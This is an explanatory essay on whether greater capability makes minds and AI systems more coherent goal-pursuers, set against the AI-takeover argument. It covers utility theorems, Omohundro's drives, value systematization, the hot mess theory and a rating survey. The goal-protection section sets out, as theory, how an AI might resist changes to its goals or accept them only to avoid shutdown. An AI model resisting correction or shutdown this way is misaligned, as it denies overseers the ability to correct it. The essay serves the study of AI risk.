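# Do more capable minds become more coherent agents or less stable ones?

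## What the question asks and why it matters for AI risk

According to a well-known argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a very capable system will pursue some goal consistently, so even a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. The argument depends on coherence, meaning behavior that fits together over time. Coherence is different from skill at solving problems, and researchers disagree about whether it increases with that skill. The question applies to people and animals as well as machines, and the evidence ranges from studies of intelligence and mental illness to repeated tests of AI models.

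Proponents of the argument worry most about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Loss of control becomes more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that they tend to act against the intentions of their developers, their users or society. It would also probably require systems to carry out complex plans over long periods, and their ability to do that depends partly on how coherent they are.

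### The argument and its disputed step

In a 2023 essay the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who takes AI risk seriously but thinks this version of it unlikely, reconstructed the argument in four steps:

1. Developers scale up and improve AI models until they have machines as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the models themselves, produces superintelligent machines, which are much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
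3. Superintelligent machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal people program or train them to pursue. (This is the step that needs coherence.)
4. If that goal departs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous, because a powerful enough machine will take extreme actions on the way to it, such as overthrowing human civilisation.

In a common illustration, a paperclip manufacturer tells its AI system to maximise production. If the system is powerful and inflexible enough, the plan that yields the most paperclips involves overthrowing governments and covering the Earth in factories. Control over people and resources is useful for almost any goal, so step 4 does not require a hostile goal.

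Steps 1 and 2 are about intelligence. Step 3 adds that the machine will consistently use its intelligence to pursue one well-defined goal. This requires what Sohl-Dickstein calls supercoherence, which is behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. A machine could in principle reach step 2 without it. It might prove theorems and design factories better than anyone, yet undo one day what it had done the day before. Such a machine could still be misaligned and do harm, but Sohl-Dickstein compares the harm to industrial accidents or misinformation, not to a takeover. Incoherence would also be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent system with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests.

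Other writers identify the same weak point. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, point out that the scenario needs systems that have the wrong objective and also "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counts the single-minded pursuit of one narrow goal among the argument's hidden assumptions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied, in *on the adolescence of technology*, that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption.

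The commenter is right about at least some versions of the argument. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the argument before criticising it, starting with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines this as consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. The 2022 outline lists reasons for the claim: goal-directed systems are commercially valuable, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more strictly. This version openly states the coherence step as a premise and gives reasons for it, and the dispute is about how good those reasons are.

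### Capability and the senses of coherence

Capability is how well a mind or system solves problems across many kinds of task. Writers on people usually call this "intelligence", as do many writers on AI. For this question, the definition has to leave out success in achieving goals in the world. A system that contradicts itself or forgets what it was doing will achieve less, so if capability meant achievement, it would already include coherence, and the claim that the two rise together would be close to true by definition. Any ranking of systems from less to more capable is also a simplification, because AI systems can do very well on difficult tests and fail at simpler tasks.

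Coherence is a broad term for behaviour that fits together. It covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others. An AI assistant that books travel, for example, is an AI agent, a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser and a memory so that it can act as well as answer. A customer gives the assistant a destination and a date, and it searches, compares and buys.

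*Preference coherence* means that a system's choices don't contradict each other and that one ranking can describe them all. Suppose the assistant finds three flights to Lisbon. Flight A costs $200 and takes nine hours, flight B costs $240 and takes seven, and flight C costs $280 and takes five. The assistant follows a sensible-looking rule of taking the faster flight if two fares are less than $50 apart and the cheaper one otherwise. It then chooses B over A and C over B, but A over C, which forms a cycle. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. No utility function can describe these choices, because A's number would have to be lower than B's, B's lower than C's, and C's lower than A's. Such a cycle makes a money pump possible, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

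*Pursuit of a single goal* is different from having coherent preferences. An assistant with perfectly coherent preferences may still weigh price, comfort, arrival time and the customer's dislike of a particular airport, and have no single aim in the ordinary sense. Goal pursuit also comes in degrees. Grace distinguishes utility maximisers, which always do whatever maximises a particular utility function given their beliefs, from "pseudo-agents", which push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to achieve it. No physical system can do enough computation to maximise utility fully, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent, but some are much closer to the ideal than others. Grace's example ranges from an ordinary thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Similarly, a travel assistant near the thermostat's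 end of the range picks the lowest fare on a list, while one near the other end might buy the airline. The paperclip story involves a system towards that far end.

*Run-to-run consistency* means giving the same result when somebody repeats or rewords the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists it as the first of four dimensions of reliability and tests whether a system behaves the same way in several runs under identical conditions. An assistant that ranks flights strictly by price in one run and strictly by duration in the next has coherent preferences within each run but poor run-to-run consistency. The assistant with the $50 rule has incoherent preferences but good run-to-run consistency, since it goes through the same cycle every time.

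*Goal persistence* means continuing to pursue one goal over a long series of actions. Suppose the customer wants a tour of eight cities for under $3,000. Forty steps after a flight is cancelled, the assistant is rebooking whatever departs soonest and has stopped checking the budget. It has failed to persist, even if it drops the budget at the same point in every run. Another assistant might keep to the budget throughout but produce a different itinerary each time, which makes it persistent but not consistent from run to run.

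These properties are easy to conflate. Even the survey in Sohl-Dickstein's essay used one question to ask raters about a single fixed utility function, a self-consistent set of goals and the absence of self-undermining behaviour. A finding about one of these properties does not necessarily apply to the others.

Psychological instability, which in people means mood disorder, psychosis or a similar disturbance, differs from having contradictory preferences. A mentally healthy traveller can easily choose in a cycle, especially among options that differ in several ways, while one with a fixed delusion about being followed may consistently plan every journey around it for years. Amodei suggests that AI models might develop personalities that would count as psychotic, paranoid or unstable in a human, and that these could lead to behaviour that is both destructive and coherent. So evidence that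 intelligent people suffer more or less mental illness than others would not directly show whether their choices are consistent. It would show even less about why an AI assistant returns different flights for the same request.

### Why consistency is not competence

A program that answers every request with "Take the 9:40 to Lisbon" is perfectly consistent from run to run and never changes course, however long it runs. We can even describe it as maximising a utility function that assigns the highest value to printing that sentence. Yet it is useless for almost every request. Trivial systems like this can score perfectly on coherence because so little in their behaviour could conflict, so we can't judge a system's capability from a high coherence score alone.

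The measure that Hägele and colleagues use makes the separation exact. They split a model's error into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes from attempt to attempt. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence runs from 0, where the error is the same every time, to 1, where all of the error comes from inconsistency. If the true fare is $300, three programs that estimate it repeatedly might score as follows. The first always answers $340. Its bias is 40, its variance is zero and its average squared error is 1,600, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second answers $260 half the time and $340 the other half. Its average answer is right, so its bias is zero, but its average squared error is again 1,600 and its error-incoherence is 1. The third alternates between $290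 and $310. Its average squared error is only 100, but all of that is variance, so its error-incoherence is also 1. The most accurate of the three programs therefore gets the highest possible score for incoherence, while the program that is always $40 too high gets the lowest.

Error-incoherence describes only a system's mistakes, and measuring it requires a correct answer. It does not show whether the system's preferences contain cycles or whether the system would keep to a budget across forty bookings.

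### Language models, scale and reasoning

Most of the AI evidence comes from language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of text. Its developers set up a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected calculating units, rather than writing the rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network's output is wrong. These strengths are the model's parameters. After a first stage of training on billions or trillions of examples, developers refine the model further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

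A model writes its answer one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process, called sampling, is the simplest reason the same question can get different answers. If the model gives "train" a probability of 60% and "plane" 40%, it will write "plane" in about four runs out of ten, and the rest of the answer will build on that word.

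Operators can switch this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports, commercial services do not reliably return the same answer. The main cause is that changes in server load alter the number of requests processed together (quoted in Willison, 2025). This number can affect the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, which can decide between two almost equally probable tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the wording of a prompt matters too, since irrelevant information in a maths problem can make models markedly less accurate. None of this variation shows by itself that a model lacks stable preferences or goals, since ten differently worded answers may all recommend the same flight.

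Model scale usually means the number of parameters, though researchers also use the term for the amount of training data or computing power. Performance improves with scale in a regular way described by scaling laws. The typical prediction error of a model with N parameters falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is a small positive number estimated from experiments. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 79% of the smaller model's error. Size is a convenient stand-in for capability because experimenters can compare models that differ in little else, but Hägele and colleagues call it an imperfect one. By early 2026, a growing share of improvement was coming from later training and from extra computation during use, so a newer model can be more capable than an older one without being larger.

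Much of that extra computation goes into reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and defends the answer line by line. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares how well each fits, and settles on the coffee bean. Developers often let users set how much reasoning a model may do, and more reasoning improves results on many problems. It also means the model samples many more tokens between question and answer.

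### Three views

One view is that more capable systems become more coherent, because contradictions and abandoned plans make a system less successful, and training, competition or the system's own corrections tend to remove them. The opposite view is Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, the hypothesis that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. A third view is that capability alone doesn't determine coherence, since equally capable systems can be more or less coherent depending on their design, training and tasks.

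## The view that greater capability brings greater coherence

The main argument for this view comes from economics. An agent whose preferences contradict each other will sometimes pay money and gain nothing, and a more capable agent should be better at noticing this waste and stopping it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines that can modify themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, explained the economics at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

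### What contradictory preferences cost

Suppose an agent owns painting A and has $100. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will always pay $1 to swap a painting for one it prefers. A dealer who owns B and C can offer it three trades.

| Trade | Why the agent accepts | Painting held afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | $100 |
| A and $1 for C | It prefers C to A | C | $99 |
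| C and $1 for B | It prefers B to C | B | $98 |
| B and $1 for A | It prefers A to B | A | $97 |

The agent now has the painting it started with and $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again, and after 33 rounds the agent has painting A and $1. Yudkowsky calls falling for such a money pump a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) does strictly better. Any consistent ranking of the paintings would prevent the loss. There are six without ties, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another.

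The loss can occur without a dealer. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the 2008 paper, Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off.

Inconsistent trade-offs cause a similar waste. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, the same money could have saved more people. To rule out every such improvement, the administrator's choices have to fit a single price per life. For example, they might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and fits the remaining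 budget, and reject every option that costs more. The administrator never has to think of that price. This example is closer to the argument about capability than the money pump is, because an agent has to make consistent choices to get the most out of limited resources, even when nobody is trying to cheat it.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can describe choices under uncertainty. Their theorem concerns gambles, which give each possible outcome a probability. A certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. The theorem has four axioms, which apply to any gambles L, M and N:

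- *Completeness*: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a chance p of L to the same chance of M, provided that both gambles give N the rest of the time.

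An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The choices fix this function except for its zero point and its unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

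The axioms also show how to find the utilities. Suppose a traveller's best outcome is a direct flight, with utility 1, and the worst is being stranded, with utility 0. Continuity implies that some gamble between these two is as good as taking the train. If that gamble is a 70% chance of the flight and a 30% chance of being stranded, the train has utility 0.7. Independence lets us substitute that gamble for the train wherever the train appears. A 50% chance of the train and a 50% chance of being stranded therefore has an expected utility of 0.35. The traveller should prefer a 40% chance of the flight and a 60% chance of being stranded, which has an expected utility of 0.4.

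Cycles violate transitivity. People also violate independence, as the Allais paradox shows. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), so no utility function can satisfy both.

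Yudkowsky shows how this can also lose the player money. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or plays the first pair of gambles, and a switch, initially set to the certain $1 million, selects which gamble is played. Before the toss, the player's choice is equivalent to the second pair of gambles, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game goes ahead after the toss, the player now prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back. If it doesn't, the player has paid the first penny for nothing.

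Yudkowsky's essay draws on several related theorems besides von Neumann–Morgenstern, including Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Under Wald's theorem, any rule for acting on observations either matches some Bayesian strategy, which starts with probabilities and updates them on evidence, or does strictly worse than one. Yudkowsky uses the essay's examples of pizza slices, fruit trades and switches to illustrate these theorems, and says explicitly that the examples are not proofs.

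### From the theorems to capable machines

None of this mathematics involves capability. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out and criticises the usual argument linking capability to coherence: agents that don't act as if they were maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies; sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies; so such agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility. Critics dispute what the theorems establish, partly because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Even if the theorems do establish the first premise, the second is a prediction about real systems that needs its own support.

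Yudkowsky defends a limited form of that prediction. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so even a superintelligent machine may go in circles in some way. But if humans can't spot those circles, the machine will look coherent to them, and treating it as coherent may be their best way to predict what it will do. A participant in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, similarly expects AI systems eventually to stop making mistakes that humans can exploit. Chess programs are a modest parallel, since the best ones still make errors but no human player can exploit them. This might be enough for an argument about danger, but it shows only that people become less able to find a system's contradictions as it grows more capable, not that the contradictions become fewer.

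Supporters of this view point to four things that could remove a system's contradictions: repair by the system itself, protection of its goals, training, and the market. Each would produce a different sort of coherence.

### Self-repair

Omohundro considers any system that has goals and can predict the results of its actions. Such a system can change itself as well as the world, and a more efficient algorithm would improve everything it does from then on, so self-improvement helps with almost any goal. But a careless modification could make the system work against its present goals for the rest of its existence, so it has a reason to establish exactly what those goals are before it changes anything. Goals can also conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much time to give each, and a utility function settles such questions. Departures from expected utility maximisation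 leave a system open to losses, so a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to eliminate those departures.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. He thinks such systems mostly become more rational. A system that already maximises expected utility will judge almost any departure from this to be a loss. An inconsistent system may have some parts that weigh consequences sensibly, and those parts will tend to gain influence over the rest. The exceptions include a system with a mistaken picture of the world, which might improve by accident, and one that loses computing power, which will become less rational.

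The argument also applies to minds and groups made of parts with different goals. If a couple spend their free time arguing about how to use it, both would gain from a compromise. Omohundro thinks the parts of any collective agent face a similar pressure to form one utility function, but allows that some arrangements might preserve the parts' differences indefinitely.

People have had the same incentive throughout history without becoming consistent. One reply in the LessWrong thread is that evolved minds are unusually hard to modify, and hormones constantly adjust the motives behind conscious plans. An engineered mind should be at least slightly easier to change, and a superintelligent one would be better at making the changes.

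Self-repair would make an agent's preferences coherent, though it would not necessarily give the agent a single goal. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro says that an agent has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so is not too expensive. An agent that loses $3 a year to a cycle in its preferences should not spend $1,000 on computing to find it. A highly capable agent might tolerate more contradictions than a weak one, because it can limit the damage they do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also notes that the pressure toward coherence applies only to creatures whose own choices might thwart their preferences.

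Researchers could test self-repair by showing systems their own contradictory choices and giving them a reason and the means to change. If the more capable systems kept as many harmful contradictions as the others, that would be strong evidence against self-repair as a route to coherence. The systems need the means to change because a chatbot that admits a contradiction in one conversation and repeats it in the next may have had no way to alter its parameters in between. Another participant in the thread expects coherence to become a subgoal only above the intelligence of an average human. That may be right, but the claim then predicts little about weaker systems, so it is harder to test on them.

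### Value systematization

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a more far-reaching change in *Value systematization*. He defines the term as an agent's "learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases" of simpler, broader ones. Scientists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example with values is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, so that honesty, for example, matters only when it serves that end. Most people don't go so far, because adopting a simpler value means overriding some of their old ones. Ngo calls the tendency to keep existing values conservatism, and treats systematization as a trade-off between conservatism and simplicity.

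An AI system might first learn to value curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources separately, because each earned reward in training. It might later treat all three as instances of gaining power over the world. Systematization could also be benign: a system that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might merge the two into benevolence towards other agents. In both cases the system moves closer to pursuing a single goal, though the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require an agent to have only one.

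A commenter on the essay asked why an agent that cares about X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to care about W instead, when it could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to leave alone. They may not determine what counts as lying, or what to do when two of them conflict, and a highly capable mind would probably have ways of finding and correcting thoughts that don't make sense. This is a reason for such a mind to clarify its values, but it needn't end up with fewer of them. Another participant observed that a mind can settle a conflict by adding an exception, and that experts' rules often become more detailed and gain more exceptions as their skill grows. This happens with chess players, although all of their exceptions serve the one aim of winning.

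Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative and gives reasons to expect AI systems to systematize less than humans do. Human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so AI systems may have less need for simple values. Values can also narrow, so a model that values resources in general may come to value only money if money is the only resource in its further training. If more capable models handled conflicts by building longer lists of exceptions, with no broader principle that predicted their choices in new cases, that would count against systematization.

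### Goal protection

A system that judges the future by its present goals will usually rate a change to those goals as a bad outcome. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning at chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. To protect its goals, such a system could store copies of its utility function in several places and check them for errors.

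Omohundro lists three situations in which a system might change its utility function. The function might refer to itself; for example, a system might value the time when its own stored utility function equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that deleting a rarely used part is worthwhile. Or the system might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to an opponent to make its threats credible. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice. The 2013 essay adds that a system might accept a partial change to avoid something worse, such as being shut down.

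Goal protection would make a system's goals persist, potentially for its whole existence. It wouldn't make them consistent, since a system could protect contradictory goals just as carefully. It also conflicts with value systematization, because an agent that protects its current values will resist replacing them with simpler ones. Ngo uses this to question the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI system ends up valuing some tiny molecular pattern. Earlier versions of the system would find that goal alien, and if they were about as conservative as humans, they would hesitate to adopt it. So a more capable system might hold its goals more persistently without its values becoming simpler.

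The clearest evidence against this route would be a capable agent that knew retraining would replace its goals, could easily prevent it, and let it happen anyway. Researchers would need to know the agent's goals beforehand, though, because an agent that values accepting correction would be acting on its existing goals when it let people retrain it.

### Training for long tasks

Self-repair and goal protection both depend on what a system does to itself, but developers may also produce coherence by training systems to succeed. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system trained to succeed at hard tasks learns to keep working around obstacles, and so to behave as though it wants the result.

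One commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar reply to Sohl-Dickstein. The commenter suggested replacing "intelligence" throughout the classic arguments about AI risk with a "general competence factor", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The commenter argued that developers who train AI systems to do useful work are selecting for this factor, and that less coherent systems will struggle in the market and perhaps in training too.

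This is a good reason to expect developers to care about coherence, but it doesn't show that coherence will rise. If general competence is intelligence multiplied by coherence, a system that scores 10 for intelligence and 0.5 for coherence has a competence of 5. A successor that scores 20 and 0.4 has a competence of 8, so the developer will prefer it even though it is less coherent. The commenter doesn't hold the strongest version of the view, and is planning for AI systems that are about as incoherent as humans, at least at first.

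Long tasks make the case stronger, because mistakes accumulate. If a system has a 1% chance at each step of losing track of its goal and never recovering, it will finish a 200-step task about 13% of the time. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the figure to about 82%. More skill at the individual steps can't make up for losing the goal. The same applies to a long proof or a large program, where each stage depends on what came before. Training on hard enough problems therefore rewards keeping to a goal, even if developers never measure this directly.

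The result would be goal persistence within a task. A travel assistant might keep to one customer's budget for 200 steps and then switch to the next customer's wishes. The paperclip scenario needs a goal that carries over from one task to another, and rewarding completed tasks doesn't obviously produce one. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively describes current models as seeking apparent success on their tasks. It attributes much of this behaviour to a mix of motives that happened to work well in training, and there may be no single coherent notion of success behind it. Training doesn't specifically target error-incoherence either. Halving both a model's squared bias and its variance makes the model more accurate but leaves its error-incoherence unchanged.

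If capability brings coherence by this route, more capable models should be able to finish longer tasks. The case for it would be much weaker if new models kept improving at short, self-contained problems but still lost track of long ones despite training on them. Success on long tasks would be weaker evidence if it came only from outside software repeatedly reminding the model of its goal.

### Market selection

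Buyers can put further pressure on an AI system to be coherent after it has been trained. If a travel company's AI assistant books flights and then cancels them for no reason, the company has to pay the fees and calm the customers, and may well switch to another supplier. Omohundro describes a harsher form of this pressure, in which competitors look for an agent's irrationalities and exploit them to take its money. Natural selection acts in a similar way on species whose rivals find weaknesses in their behaviour. But he points out that both processes act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving system could look for all of its weaknesses in advance.

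The market should therefore favour run-to-run consistency and goal persistence in the work that customers pay for and can check. It gives developers little reason to remove contradictions that harm nobody. Buyers can also get more consistent results without a more consistent model. If a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, a company can ask it five times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 94% of the time.

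Sales could provide evidence against this route. If buyers kept choosing more capable but more erratic systems over steadier ones at similar prices, even for work where inconsistency is costly, that would suggest they value problem-solving enough to accept less coherence. Buyers may also want systems that give up a goal readily instead of protecting it. A travel company needs an assistant that keeps to a customer's budget for the whole trip but drops the plan as soon as the customer cancels.

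## The view that greater capability brings less coherence

In March 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed in his hot mess theory that more intelligent agents are less coherent and may even sabotage themselves more. He offered this as a hypothesis to test because he thought too many ideas about AI risk rested only on long written arguments.

### Reasons for the theory

Sohl-Dickstein's main example is people. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they constantly undermine their own plans. He also doubts that smarter people are more consistent.

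He saw something similar in the language models of the time. When a model did something unexpected, the output was usually just badly thought out, and a slightly different prompt or another random sample would have changed it. The model was almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own instead of following its instructions. His observation concerns consistency between runs as much as goals.

His more general argument is that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which he expects to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. A creature with three drives has three pairs that could conflict, while one with 30 drives has 435. But a more intelligent creature may also be better at settling conflicts. The argument works only if conflicts increase faster than the ability to settle them, and Sohl-Dickstein doesn't show that they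 do.

Sohl-Dickstein gives two reasons why training may not give an AI model the single goal it needs, even though training reduces a well-defined error. First, people mostly use a trained model for things it was not trained on. For example, they may ask a model that learned to predict text to plan a holiday. Second, reinforcement learning usually has no fixed objective. It often uses outdated data, and it may train two models together, one choosing actions and the other estimating how good they are, so that each changes what the other is learning. He makes a similar point about evolution. Peacocks' tails spread because they helped individual males outcompete rivals, even though such traits can make a whole species less fit.

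### The 2023 survey

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew. All of them had or were working towards a PhD, and they had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each drew up a list: one of well-known machine learning models, one of non-human organisms, one of well-known people, and one of institutions such as companies and governments. The lists contained 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also drawn up the list of organisms, so the 15 roles needed only 14 people. (The 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues gives the number of participants as 15.)

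Sohl-Dickstein told the intelligence raters to judge capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively an entity used it. A brilliant but disorganised person could therefore rank highly. He put the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
- How closely does that behaviour match "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"?
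- How far is the entity from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

For machine learning models, he asked raters to consider how a model behaves in use, not during training.

He took several precautions against bias. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each rater. Nobody ranked the entities on both attributes, so no rater could build a relationship between the two into the answers. The list of people included some fictional characters. He decided before the ranking began to analyse them separately, and their rankings were too noisy to interpret.

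Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the ranks. Among living creatures, institutions and machine learning models, the entities that one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub Kraus describes the relationship as strong for living creatures and machine learning models and moderate for institutions.

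However, raters judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution might explain this, since it preserves extra intelligence only in animals that use it to survive and reproduce. He also speculates that internal rules let institutions pursue a goal more coherently than individuals can. But at least one rater had placed every institution above every individual in intelligence because institutions are made of people, so some of the gaps between categories may come from comparing things that are hard to compare. If the gaps are real, something besides intelligence must also affect coherence.

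The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The pattern was larger than the standard errors, so Sohl-Dickstein doesn't think this disagreement explains it. But he thinks the disagreement should make us suspicious about what the raters were measuring.

### What the coherence question measured

The three wordings refer to different things, which is probably one cause of the disagreement. A participant in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong post by the user RobertM, argued that the wordings about a utility function and a set of goals suggest something that wants one specific, well-defined thing. On that reading, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The wording about self-undermining behaviour concerns parts of an agent that work against each other, as in a person who keeps making the same commitment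 and abandoning it. An agent with many complicated goals could pursue them without undermining itself, so it would rank low in coherence on the first reading and high on the second.

Another participant thought that the raters were judging something real, namely how well an entity's parts work together compared with how well they could. By that standard, Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is much more capable. Similarly, a student who memorises some theorems without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics can solve more problems, but less of what they know fits together. The participant suggested calling this quality "relative coherence", and using "absolute coherence" for the ability to combine many things at all. A start-up that achieves 90% of what its ten employees could do together has more relative coherence than a company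 that achieves 30% of what its 100,000 employees could, but the company coordinates far more work.

This is probably the best argument for the hot mess theory, because it explains how greater capability could reduce coherence. A system may acquire new abilities faster than it integrates them. But the argument about AI takeover depends mainly on whether a system can direct many actions towards one goal, and that ability can grow even while relative coherence falls.

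The 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues made the problem of definition worse. It presented the old survey alongside its experiments, reversed the coherence ranks and labelled the result "error-incoherence". The raters had never judged how much of an entity's error came from variance, and nobody could calculate that for an oak tree without first deciding what counts as a correct answer for one. RobertM objected to treating the survey as a separate line of evidence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence. One of those two was the survey, so half of that support consists of opinions about a different property.

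### Incoherence and the observer

Simple creatures may also seem coherent because we understand what they are doing. Sohl-Dickstein himself raises the possibility that crows are as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand fewer of their actions because crows are smarter.

An older mathematical result shows how this could happen. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (Frosini, 2008) models a small artificial world in which an observer watches a creature and its surroundings. The creature is contradictory if it reacts differently to two situations that look the same to the observer. Its "intelligence" is the number of steps it survives. Frosini assumes that the surroundings always respond in the same way to what the observer sees, and proves that any creature with a finite life must be contradictory if it survives more steps than there are situations the observer can tell apart.

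Suppose the observer can distinguish three states of the creature and four of its surroundings, making 12 possible situations. If the creature survives for more than 12 steps, some situation must occur twice. If it always reacted to the same situation in the same way, events would repeat from then on and it would never die. Since it does die, it must have reacted differently to what looked like the same situation.

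The theorem is about survival time and doesn't show that better problem-solvers contradict themselves more. An observer who could see more detail might find a good reason for each change. Frosini gives the example of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected his own early philosophy. A casual reader may see this as a contradiction, while an expert sees a reasoned change of mind. Frosini also suggests that apparently contradictory behaviour may allow a creature to survive when its world changes.

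This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's point that a superintelligent machine would look coherent to us because we couldn't find its mistakes. We might miss a cycle in a machine's preferences, and we might also miss the purpose behind its sensible actions. Both errors make human impressions a worse guide to coherence as the thing being judged becomes more capable, and the survey consists entirely of such impressions.

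### The raters and the lists

Six people from similar backgrounds are too few to show how people in general judge coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot whose results are suggestive rather than definitive. Kraus considers the sample too small and the coherence ratings probably inaccurate. He suspects some raters were judging whether an entity contained distinct personalities. Agreement between raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. One reader who examined the published data reported that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, above an oak tree.

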